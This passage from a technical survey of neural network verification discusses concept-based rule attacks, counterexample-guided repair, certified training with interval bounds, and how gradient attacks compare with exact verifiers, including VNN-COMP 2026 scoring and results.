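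Dankworth and Schwalbe first prove that ordinary attacks are special cases of attacks on rules. An untargeted attack on a stop sign, which succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, is an attack on the rule "if true, then stop sign". A targeted attack, which succeeds only if the network predicts one chosen wrong class, such as give way, is an attack on the rule "if true, then not give way". The condition "true" always holds, so no concept restricts either attack.

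The paper's second theorem is that adding concepts to the condition never enlarges the set of outputs that count as a successful attack. An attack breaks the stop-sign rule only if the network outputs "red", "octagonal" and "not stop sign", whereas an ordinary attack requires only "not stop sign". Of the eight possible combinations of these three yes-or-no outputs, four count as successes for the ordinary attack, and one of those four also breaks the rule.

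The formal statement compares only the sets of class outputs. Under the paper's definitions, these two sets are normally the same size, because any class output can occur with any concept outputs. The reduction from four to one appears only when the comparison includes the concept outputs too.

The theorem also compares only rules with the same conclusion. An attack that starts from a stop sign can break the rule "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign" by lowering the octagon output while the network still predicts "stop sign". The same result would be a failure for an ordinary untargeted attack on that photograph. Adding concepts to one rule makes success rarer, but adding more rules makes it easier, because breaking any one of them is enough.

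### Does a smaller target help?

Dankworth and Schwalbe hypothesise that concepts will reduce the search space in practice and that the resulting examples will be especially efficient for retraining. Neither claim follows from the theorem. PGD searches the same ε-cube whatever the rule is, and successes are harder to find when the cube contains fewer of them. If 4% of the cube fooled the classifier but only 1% also kept both concepts, random search would need 100 attempts on average instead of 25.

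An exact search could benefit from discarding regions where a concept is absent. Each concept corresponds to a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) in its hidden layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe sketch a method that works backwards through the network and intersects these half-spaces. They expect it to be efficient but give no timings. But working backwards through ReLU layers leads to the same exponential growth that limits complete verifiers.

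An experiment on program code gives some evidence that rule violations are rarer than changes in the predicted label. Dankworth and colleagues trained a small language model to detect vulnerable C functions, then applied random changes that preserve what the code does, such as renaming variables or inserting dead code. On average, 27,032 altered functions per run changed the model's answer, while 2,536 changed whether a rule linking memory-safety concepts to vulnerability held. The second figure includes cases where a broken rule became satisfied, so it overstates how many violations the search created.

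The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, fell from 0.569 to 0.423 after retraining on answer-flipping examples and rose to 0.587 after retraining on the same number of rule-flipping examples. The rise is smaller than the variation between runs. These scores come from unaltered code, so they do not measure robustness.

### Retraining on traffic signs

The image experiments used MNIST, GTSRB and a biased version of GTSRB. In the biased version, each image had a small rectangle on the left in a colour unique to the image's class, so a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs. Dankworth and colleagues retrained five kinds of network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They compared PGD with an attack that lowers the truth of a set of rules under min/max logic, and with a reversed attack that raises it. The table shows F1 scores for the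 networks trained on biased signs. The low scores before retraining suggest that the test images lacked these rectangles.

| Network | Before retraining | PGD | Rule attack | Reversed rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

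Dankworth and colleagues conclude that attacking rules removes such shortcuts better than PGD, but the evidence is weak. The largest gain over PGD is 0.020, for ResNet-8, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 between runs. Only the Vision Transformer's gain exceeds its standard deviation. Almost all of the improvement comes from retraining on altered images of any kind, since even the reversed attack did about as well as PGD.

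Training on rule violations also did not protect the rules better than PGD training. On ordinary traffic signs under the rule attack, LeNet-5 satisfied 21% of the rules before retraining and 84% after either kind of training. The Vision Transformer satisfied 65% after PGD training and 56% after rule training. Against PGD, the rule-trained transformer had an F1 score of 0.689, compared with 0.866 for the PGD-trained one.

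The robustness scores may all be too high. Three of the five PGD-trained MNIST networks scored the same on attacked images as on clean ones, with scores as high as 0.998, well above the accuracy Mądry and colleagues measured under their strongest attacks. The team may have computed the attacks on the original networks and reused them on the retrained ones, which is an easier test than computing new attacks on the retrained networks.

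The perturbation size makes the violations hard to interpret. The team chose ε = 0.3 on MNIST and kept it for the colour images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this ε allows a red pixel with values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is grey, so a "red" output that drops to 0 is correct.

Some of the printed rules also contradict each other. One requires every 8 to contain a crossing, while another allows crossings only in a 4 or a 7, so any image classified as an 8 breaks at least one of them even without an attack. Under another rule, every round sign with a red border is a no-entry sign, although the list also describes speed limit signs as round with a red border.

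### What the concept classifiers detect

An attack can break a rule by fooling only the added classifier. Suppose the stop-sign score depends on one hidden value, while the octagon classifier relies on another that was only correlated with octagons in its training images. Changing the second value switches the octagon output on or off without changing the network's decision.

Whether an attack must cause a wrong class prediction to break a rule depends on the rule and the starting image. An attack that starts from a photograph of a stop sign can break "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" only by changing the predicted class, which is a real error as long as the image still shows a stop sign. An attack that starts from a speed-limit sign can instead make the concept classifiers detect a red octagon while the network still correctly predicts a speed limit. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts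 to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them, because concept outputs are noisy.

The 2026 paper tested the classifiers on artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. On real roads, octagons and the word "STOP" always appear together, so a classifier trained on real signs could confuse them. Before retraining, the networks trained on ordinary signs had F1 scores of at least 0.999 for red and at least 0.988 for octagons. Their scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.904 for the stop symbol, which is also part of the experiment's stop-sign rule.

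A good score does not prove that a classifier detects its intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts, such as "car", on the hidden layers of an image network. For each concept, they then collected images without it that the classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to recognise those images. The second classifiers were trained without any examples of the concept, yet they averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, compared with 81% for the first classifiers and 50% for guessing. One car classifier responded partly to roads and vegetation. Random combinations of shape, colour and symbol guard against some of these confusions, but only among the features that the designers vary.

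The vector can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors*. They showed that manipulating the vector can change how important a concept appears to be for a class.

Retraining changes the hidden layers while the concept classifiers stay fixed, which causes another problem that Dankworth and Schwalbe had anticipated. After VGG-16 was retrained on the rule attack, the F1 score of its stop-symbol classifier fell from 0.904 to 0.018, yet the share of rules that the network satisfied on ordinary signs rose from 91.0% to 95.6%. A classifier that no longer detects anything can raise this share, because its rules then hold trivially. Dankworth and colleagues therefore do not use it as their main result.

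One way to isolate faulty logic is to try to change the class prediction while holding the concept predictions constant. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) does this with a modified version of PGD. When a step almost changes a concept prediction, the method cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible. This keeps the concept predictions the same, but they may have been wrong before the attack.

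Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest comparing attacks on the class, the concepts and the rule on the same network. If attacks on the class and on the concepts produce similar examples, the network probably errs because it loses the concepts. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives some reason to expect this, since it found that ordinary attacks change the concepts in hidden layers and that strong ones replace some of them. The 2026 experiments did not test this because they did not include an attack on the concepts alone.

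## Training towards a proof: repair with counterexamples and certified training

Retraining on attacked inputs, as in the traffic-sign experiments, can make a network resist the attack used in training, but counterexamples may remain. Two groups of methods aim for a network that a verifier can prove correct. Counterexample-guided repair alternates between finding violations and retraining until a verifier finds none. Certified training minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss, which also makes the network easier to verify.

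### The repair loop

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) is a repair tool for properties whose precondition is a hyper-rectangle. It turns the postcondition into a satisfaction function that is negative exactly at counterexamples, using the minimum over conditions joined by "and" and the maximum over conditions joined by "or". For property 2 of ACAS Xu, this function is the highest of the other four scores minus the COC score.

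The loop works as follows:

1. Search the allowed region for an input that makes the satisfaction function negative, using a fast falsifier.
2. If the search finds one, add it to the list of counterexamples and retrain the network with a penalty for each violation on the list. Double the penalty weight of any violation that remains and retrain again. Once all are gone, return to step 1.
3. If the search finds nothing, run a verifier.
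4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, go to step 2. If it proves the property, stop.

The retraining loss is

L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −sᵢ(θ)),

where L is the ordinary loss, sᵢ(θ) is the satisfaction function at counterexample i, and μᵢ is its penalty weight, which starts at 1. In the two-input network, the counterexample (0.7, 0.3) has a margin of −0.1, so its penalty starts at 0.1. If retraining left the margin unchanged, the penalty would rise to 0.2, then 0.4. In property-driven training, by contrast, a network can keep some violations if removing them would cost too much accuracy.

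Cordeiro and colleagues note that researchers sometimes train a network for one version of a property and verify another. Using the satisfaction function in both the falsifier and the retraining loss reduces this risk.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with DL2 and with nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. The table shows how many repairs the verifier ERAN confirmed, with the median accuracy of the repaired networks in brackets.

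| Task | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 cases | 28 (99.5%) | 29 (87.6%) | 3 (93.4%) |
| MNIST, 100 cases | 100 (96.0%) | 84 (97.3%) | 10 (91.9%) |
| CIFAR-10, 100 cases | 88 (69.6%) | not supported | 100 (61.8%) |

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes on ACAS Xu were among the 33 cases for property 2. In the other five, and in the three cases with other specifications (property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties), either SpecRepair ran out of time or ERAN could not decide whether the repair had worked. Accuracy here means agreement with the original network on inputs spread evenly over the input space, because the training data are not public. Very few of those inputs fall in property 2's small region, so the 99.5% shows that repair did little damage elsewhere, but not how good the new advice is inside the region. (One repaired network has a listed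 accuracy of 14.5%, although its scores differ from the original's by only 0.15 on average. This is probably a misprint.)

For images, each case covers the inputs within ε = 0.03 of a single image. When SpecRepair repaired a network for ten MNIST images at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts, but median accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.1%. The CIFAR-10 results do not show how much accuracy is lost through repair, because the original network was only 58.6% accurate. Both tools improved its accuracy, probably because it was undertrained and benefited from the extra training.

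### Whether the loop ends

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether this loop always stops. They wrote repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every allowed input x.

Here J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task, and s is the satisfaction function. The problem has infinitely many constraints, one per allowed input. Each round of the loop solves an easier problem, with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far. If the loop stops, its solution is also optimal for the full problem, at least locally, because it is optimal under fewer constraints and satisfies all of them.

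Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for linear models with linear properties if each round uses the worst counterexample. That counterexample always lies at one of the input region's finitely many corners, and a corner can't violate the property again once its constraint has been added. A similar argument covers single ReLU units. For networks with an unbounded input region, they constructed a case in which the loop runs forever. They left open the case that matters most in practice, a full network with a bounded input region, because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and move after each retraining.

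The choice of counterexample can decide whether the loop stops. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number θ and outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. The goal is to find the θ closest to zero that meets this requirement, which is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1, and retraining with it gives θ = 1 in one round. But a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds could return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on. Each retraining raises θ just enough to fix the latest violation, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

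This problem did not appear in their experiments. On the larger networks (MNIST and ACAS Xu), finding the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but each search took so long that stopping at the first violation was usually faster overall.

Starting with a fast falsifier worked even better. For 50 groups of 25 MNIST images, the team began each repair with the PGD-like attack BIM and used the verifier only when BIM found no more counterexamples. BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier and could find worse violations. The verifier often still found counterexamples that BIM had missed, so several more rounds of repair followed.

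Linear models do not need the loop, because the result about corners lets an optimiser enforce the property at every corner from the start. On models that predict where a record sits in a database, this direct method met the stricter of two specifications in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for SpecRepair.

### Safety certificates for controllers

Repair has become a common way to train safety certificates. A certificate is a function V that marks the states from which a controller will keep a machine safe forever. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, represent V with a neural network and count a state x as safe if V(x) ≤ 0. Two properties must hold for every state:

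- if V(x) ≤ 0, then x does not break the safety limits;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the state one time step later.

If no state in the marked region breaks a limit or leads out of the region, a machine that starts there will never leave the region or break a limit. The attack searches for a state that violates either condition.

This search is harder than an attack on a box because the marked region has a curved boundary that moves whenever training changes V. Yang and colleagues turn the PGD step sideways so that the search can continue along the boundary. Only shortening each step until it stays inside the region works badly near the boundary, because the gradient there often points almost straight out and the steps become tiny.

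Their software, cersyve, trains V in three stages. It first fits V to simulated states, then repeatedly attacks batches of 1,000 states and retrains on the counterexamples. When the attack has found nothing for some time, an exact verifier checks V. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training returns to the second stage. The table shows five of the nine control tasks. Its last column gives the share, estimated by simulation, of truly safe states that the finished certificate marks as safe.

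| Task | State variables | Verifier calls | Final proof (seconds) | Safe states marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 94.0% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 4 | 1.4 | 75.0% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 | 171.5 | 40.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 2 | 311.9 | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 15 | 5.5 | 40.3% |

Cersyve obtained a proof on all nine tasks. For the robot arm, the first 14 verifier calls failed, each after the attack had stopped finding counterexamples.

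The last column shows the drawback of repair. Retraining tends to shrink the marked region, and a certificate that marks no state as safe satisfies both properties trivially. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a loss term that favours marking any state that obeys the limits and enters the region in one step. Even so, the certificates for the robot arm and the cart and pole mark only about 40% of the safe states, so a controller that relies on them would be unnecessarily cautious.

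The proofs also have a limited scope. For machines with nonlinear motion, Yang and colleagues replaced the equations of motion with a neural network trained to imitate them. The proof applies to this learned model, and the real machine may behave differently.

Other work supports the use of counterexamples in training. *SEEV* (2024) trained certificates of a related kind with three random seeds for each network size. In one configuration, all three runs passed verification when training included counterexamples, and none did without them. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the loop "surprisingly works" on many kinds of certificate, despite combining an imprecise learner with an exact verifier.

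### Training on a proved bound

Repair is poorly suited to image classifiers because proving a property for one image guarantees nothing about other images. Certified training applies a bound to every training image, so that robustness carries over to new images as accuracy does.

The bound usually comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound on every unit's value, layer by layer. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it combines positive weights with the inputs' lower bounds and negative weights with their upper bounds. For the upper bound, it does the opposite. It then applies ReLU to both ends of each interval.

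In the two-input network with ε = 0.15, both inputs range from 0.35 to 0.65. IBP subtracts the highest y_B, 0.95, from the lowest y_A, 0.7, which gives the loose bound of −0.25 from the first section. The true worst margin is higher, at 0.05, because raising x1 raises both scores and part of the effect cancels out. IBP ignores such dependencies at every layer, so the error usually grows with depth.

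Training can remove much of this looseness by changing the network. Suppose the scores were y_A = ReLU(2·x2) and y_B = ReLU(x1). At the centre they would still be 1.0 and 0.5, and the margin throughout this square would still be 2·x2 − x1, so the predictions there would not change. But each input now affects only one score, so IBP gives the exact worst margin, 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, which makes this network easier to verify than the original.

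Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) observed in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training with crude interval bounds consistently works better than training with more precise ones. This may be partly because a bound that is loose for ordinary networks can become fairly tight for networks trained on it.

Training a network to tighten the bound also restricts what it can learn. According to *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, adversarial training generally leaves networks too hard to certify, while certified training over-regularises them, lowering their accuracy on ordinary images. Training on IBP is also unstable at first, so early versions raised ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data.

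### Combining an attack with a bound

Two recent methods choose a loss between these extremes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe both.

**SABR** uses PGD to find a damaging point, then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the whole region. A parameter τ sets the size of the small box relative to the full one. With τ = 0.2 in the example, the box reaches 0.03 in each direction. Its centre is placed at (0.62, 0.38) so that the box stays inside the allowed region. The margin at the centre is 0.14, and IBP subtracts 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, which gives −0.01.

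**MTL-IBP** computes the loss at the attacked point and the IBP loss for the whole region, then takes a weighted average:

α · L_IBP + (1 − α) · L_attack.

The table shows the cross-entropy losses for the example with ε = 0.15.

| Method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Adversarial training | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| SABR, τ = 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.698 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.2 | 0.05 and −0.25 | 0.700 |
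| IBP | −0.25 | 0.826 |

Setting τ or α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP. Between these values, neither loss is a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss in general, because SABR ignores most of the region and MTL-IBP mixes in an attack that may miss the worst point. The robustness guarantee comes from a complete verifier that checks the trained network.

The weights control a trade-off between standard accuracy (on unaltered images) and certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Researchers usually reported one setting per method, which made comparisons unreliable. *CTBench* retuned the older methods and found that the newer ones' advantage shrank significantly. Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's best combinations of standard and certified accuracy. They also found less progress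 in recent years than earlier papers had suggested, especially for large ε. SABR was generally better where high standard accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

### Certified networks in 2026

For the 2026 verification competition, Kaulen supplied six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report each classifier's performance on 10,000 test images, with the verifier α,β-CROWN limited to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The wide networks have more units per layer.

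| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

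An ε of 2/255 lets each colour value change by two of its 255 brightness steps. Certified training greatly reduces standard accuracy even at this small ε. For comparison, the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in the DL2 experiments had a standard accuracy of 92.18%, although it had a different design. At 8/255, the certified networks misclassify more than four in ten unaltered images.

The timeouts make the first two rows hard to compare. The normal network's true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the 658 undecided images are robust, and the wide network's lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training.

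### Certified training for other properties

Interval bounds can be computed for any hyper-rectangle, and a postcondition made of comparisons between scores can be turned into a loss on those bounds. Certified training could therefore be applied to rules like those for ACAS Xu or cersyve. The main obstacle is that these rules cover large regions, where interval bounds are very loose.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on training controllers and their certificates, recommends splitting the region into smaller pieces and training on the bound for each. In the two-input network with ε = 0.15, IBP on the whole square gives a margin of −0.25. The lowest bound is −0.10 with 4 equal squares, −0.025 with 16, and 0.0125 with 64, which proves the property. Halving every side multiplies the number of pieces by 2ⁿ for n inputs, so splitting every input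 works for controllers with a few inputs but not for images with thousands. The tutorial also suggests adding a loss at counterexamples, which is the main idea of repair, and counterexamples are easier to find in smaller pieces.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) remove the separate verifier in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. A barrier certificate is a function that separates all the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Their training loss bounds the violation of every condition the certificate must meet, over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. A loss of zero in DL2 does not prove that its condition holds.

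## Checking attacks against exact verifiers, from 2017 to the 2026 competition

Repair and certified training both end by running a verifier, because an attack can miss violations. Researchers have also used verifiers to measure how often gradient attacks miss them, first on very small networks and later on thousands of competition problems.

### The closest possible adversarial example

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the verifier Reluplex to find the closest adversarial example to an image, then compared its distance with that of an attack's best result. Reluplex can only answer whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so the team ran a binary search:

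1. Run an ordinary attack. The distance of its adversarial example is the upper limit, and the lower limit is 0.
2. Ask the verifier whether an adversarial example exists within the midpoint of the two limits.
3. If it finds one, lower the upper limit to that distance. If it proves that none exists, raise the lower limit to the midpoint.
4. Repeat until the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

In the two-input network from the first section, FGSM finds a counterexample at distance 0.2. The verifier then proves the property at 0.1 and 0.15, finds a counterexample at 0.175, and proves the property at 0.1625. After at most eight queries, the lower and upper limits are both within 0.001 of the true value, 1/6.

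These experiments used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which takes many gradient steps to minimise the distance from the original image plus a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the wrong class the attacker wants, and it is zero once the network predicts that wrong class.

Reluplex could handle only small networks, so the team used an MNIST classifier with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy. They tried to make the network classify each of ten images as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network and distance measure. They repeated the searches on a copy adversarially trained with PGD. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished.

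| Network | Distance | Searches finished | Attack's average distance | Average true minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Few L1 searches finished on the ordinary network, partly because the verifier computes absolute values as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

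If the true minimum distance is 0.193 and an attack finds an adversarial example only at 0.211, the gap matters only for properties with ε between those numbers. For these, the attack fails although an adversarial example exists, so the network wrongly appears robust. The attack's result is correct at ε = 0.15, where no adversarial example exists, and at ε = 0.25, where it finds one.

Many errors were larger than the averages, with the closest adversarial example 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient descent initially moving away from the best solution and settling in a local minimum. A small step towards the known solution was enough for the attack to find it, but random starting steps helped little.

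The method can also test a defence against every possible attack. In the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average true minimum distance to an adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The gap between the distance the attack found and the true minimum stayed at about 12%, so the network had not just learned to resist one kind of attack. But in seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the closest adversarial example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

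These results come from ten images and a tiny network. The searches that finished on the ordinary network were also atypical, because the attack's average distance was 0.042 on them, compared with 0.063 on all 90.

### An attack that searches through ReLU patterns

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) applied the approach to larger networks and gave the first exact accuracies for MNIST classifiers under L∞ attack. It assigns each ReLU a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A general-purpose solver then searches for the input and variable values that give the lowest margin. The search can find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, but it may take hours even on a small network.

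*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster version, BaB-Attack. It uses branch and bound, the method behind most complete verifiers. The search picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two branches, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. It then computes a lower bound on the margin in each branch. If the bound is positive, the branch contains no adversarial example and the search discards it. Otherwise, it splits the branch again. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and the lowest margin is easy to compute.

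A verifier must eliminate every branch, so it usually works on the one with the worst bound and builds a wide, shallow tree. An attacker needs only one successful branch and should get to the bottom quickly. BaB-Attack combines three techniques:

- **Beam search** splits several ReLUs at once and keeps a limited number of branches, favouring those with the most negative bounds.
- **Diving** uses a pool of near misses from PGD. If at least 90% of them agree on whether a ReLU is on, for instance, the search fixes it that way.
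- **Local search** starts from a good near miss, keeps most of its ReLUs fixed, and lets a solver change those on which the near misses disagree.

The team first attacked all correctly classified test images with two kinds of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and with AutoAttack. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images where every attack failed. Finally, they ran BaB-Attack and the general-purpose solver for up to an hour each on every image still undecided.

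| Network | Broken by PGD or AutoAttack | Undecided | Then broken by the solver | Then broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

Across the six networks, the standard attacks found adversarial examples for 13,430 images, and BaB-Attack found them for another 88. The standard attacks therefore missed between 0.7% and 19% of the violations, where the upper figure assumes that every undecided image has an adversarial example. These attacks were unusually thorough, and PGD with a few dozen steps and no restarts would miss more.

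Verification left only one image undecided across two other CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with certified methods. On these networks, the standard attacks missed at most one violation out of 1,535.

Simpler methods could find some of the missed examples. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, found adversarial examples for seven of the undecided MNIST images when Zhang and colleagues gave it many more steps than usual. On network B, beam search alone succeeded on six images, and adding local search raised this to 31, so near misses from PGD were a valuable starting point.

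BaB-Attack's successful attacks took 36 to 167 seconds on average, about a tenth of the solver's time on the harder networks. Gradient attacks often take only a few seconds. Zhang reports in the slides *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that the team built the method into α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 verification competition.

### How the 2026 competition scores an answer

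The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 cases in 24 benchmarks, written in VNN-LIB. For each case, a tool could answer that the property holds or is violated, or leave the case undecided. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and an undecided case earned nothing. Guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 cases the same weight as one with 1,080. Negative totals counted as zero. NeuralSAT, for example, answered 963 safeNLP cases correctly but received 86 penalties, so its total was −3,270 points and its score on that benchmark was zero.

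For most cases, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample for the organisers to check. The organisers cannot check the answer "holds" in the same way, because most verifiers do not output a proof that another program could examine. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

A false "holds" is therefore not penalised if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from 2023, in which Marabou returned "holds" for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers and no participant could find a violation. The organisers later discovered that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

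The same weakness affects the 2026 results for vision transformers. The tool ACT received full credit for answering "holds" on all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed images that PGD could break. ACT's answers may all be right, but its score is not enough to confirm that.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding in computer arithmetic complicates checking a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, which in effect enlarged the region the attacker could search.

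For example, with ε = 1/6, the lowest margin of the two-input network is exactly 0, so the property holds. If the checker allows inputs to lie 0.0001 outside the square, an attacker can reach a margin of −0.0003 and report a violation. A verifier that proved the property would also be right, because its proof would cover only inputs within the square.

In 2026, the input had to satisfy every constraint exactly. This is a reasonable demand, because an attacker can clip each number to its bounds before submitting it. Outputs are harder to control, since two programs may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different scores. The organisers therefore computed the outputs themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks, and distinguished two kinds of valid counterexample:

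- If the outputs met the conditions for a violation exactly, the tool earned its points and any tool that had answered "holds" received a penalty.
- If the outputs missed those conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool earned its points, but the result could not be used against other tools.

Two contradictory answers can still both earn points in the second situation. The reference program also rounds, so its result on a borderline input, though reproducible, may be mathematically wrong.

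### Who found the violations

The table gives the regular-track results reported by Ladner and colleagues. Penalties include false "holds" answers as well as missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Place | Tool | Violations found | "Holds" answers credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
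| 4 | NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Agate was penalized because the bug described earlier made its counterexamples invalid. Vibecheck, which placed second, is a verifier that two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

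Adding up the highest count on each benchmark gives at least 1,183 violated properties. The text benchmark safeNLP accounts for 662 of them.

SuperSimple is the most useful entrant for judging gradient attacks because its method is so simple. It runs PGD, and if that finds no violation, it tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs, without splitting the problem into branches. Konstantin Kaulen entered it as a baseline to show which benchmarks simple techniques can solve. It found 85% as many violations as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 27% as many properties, so most of the winner's advantage came from proofs.

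The next table compares the two tools with SobolBox on benchmarks where their counts differ. SobolBox works only from the network's inputs and outputs. A dash means the tool does not appear in that benchmark's results.

| Benchmark | Most violations found by any tool | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
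| TinyImageNet | 39 | 38 | 35 | – |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Traffic signs | 36 | 36 | – | – |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 45 | 0 | – |

SuperSimple found 973 of at least 993 violations (98%) on the benchmarks for which it has results, excluding SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, which are artificial tests for verifiers. Without safeNLP, where it found every known violation, the figure is 311 of 331 (94%).

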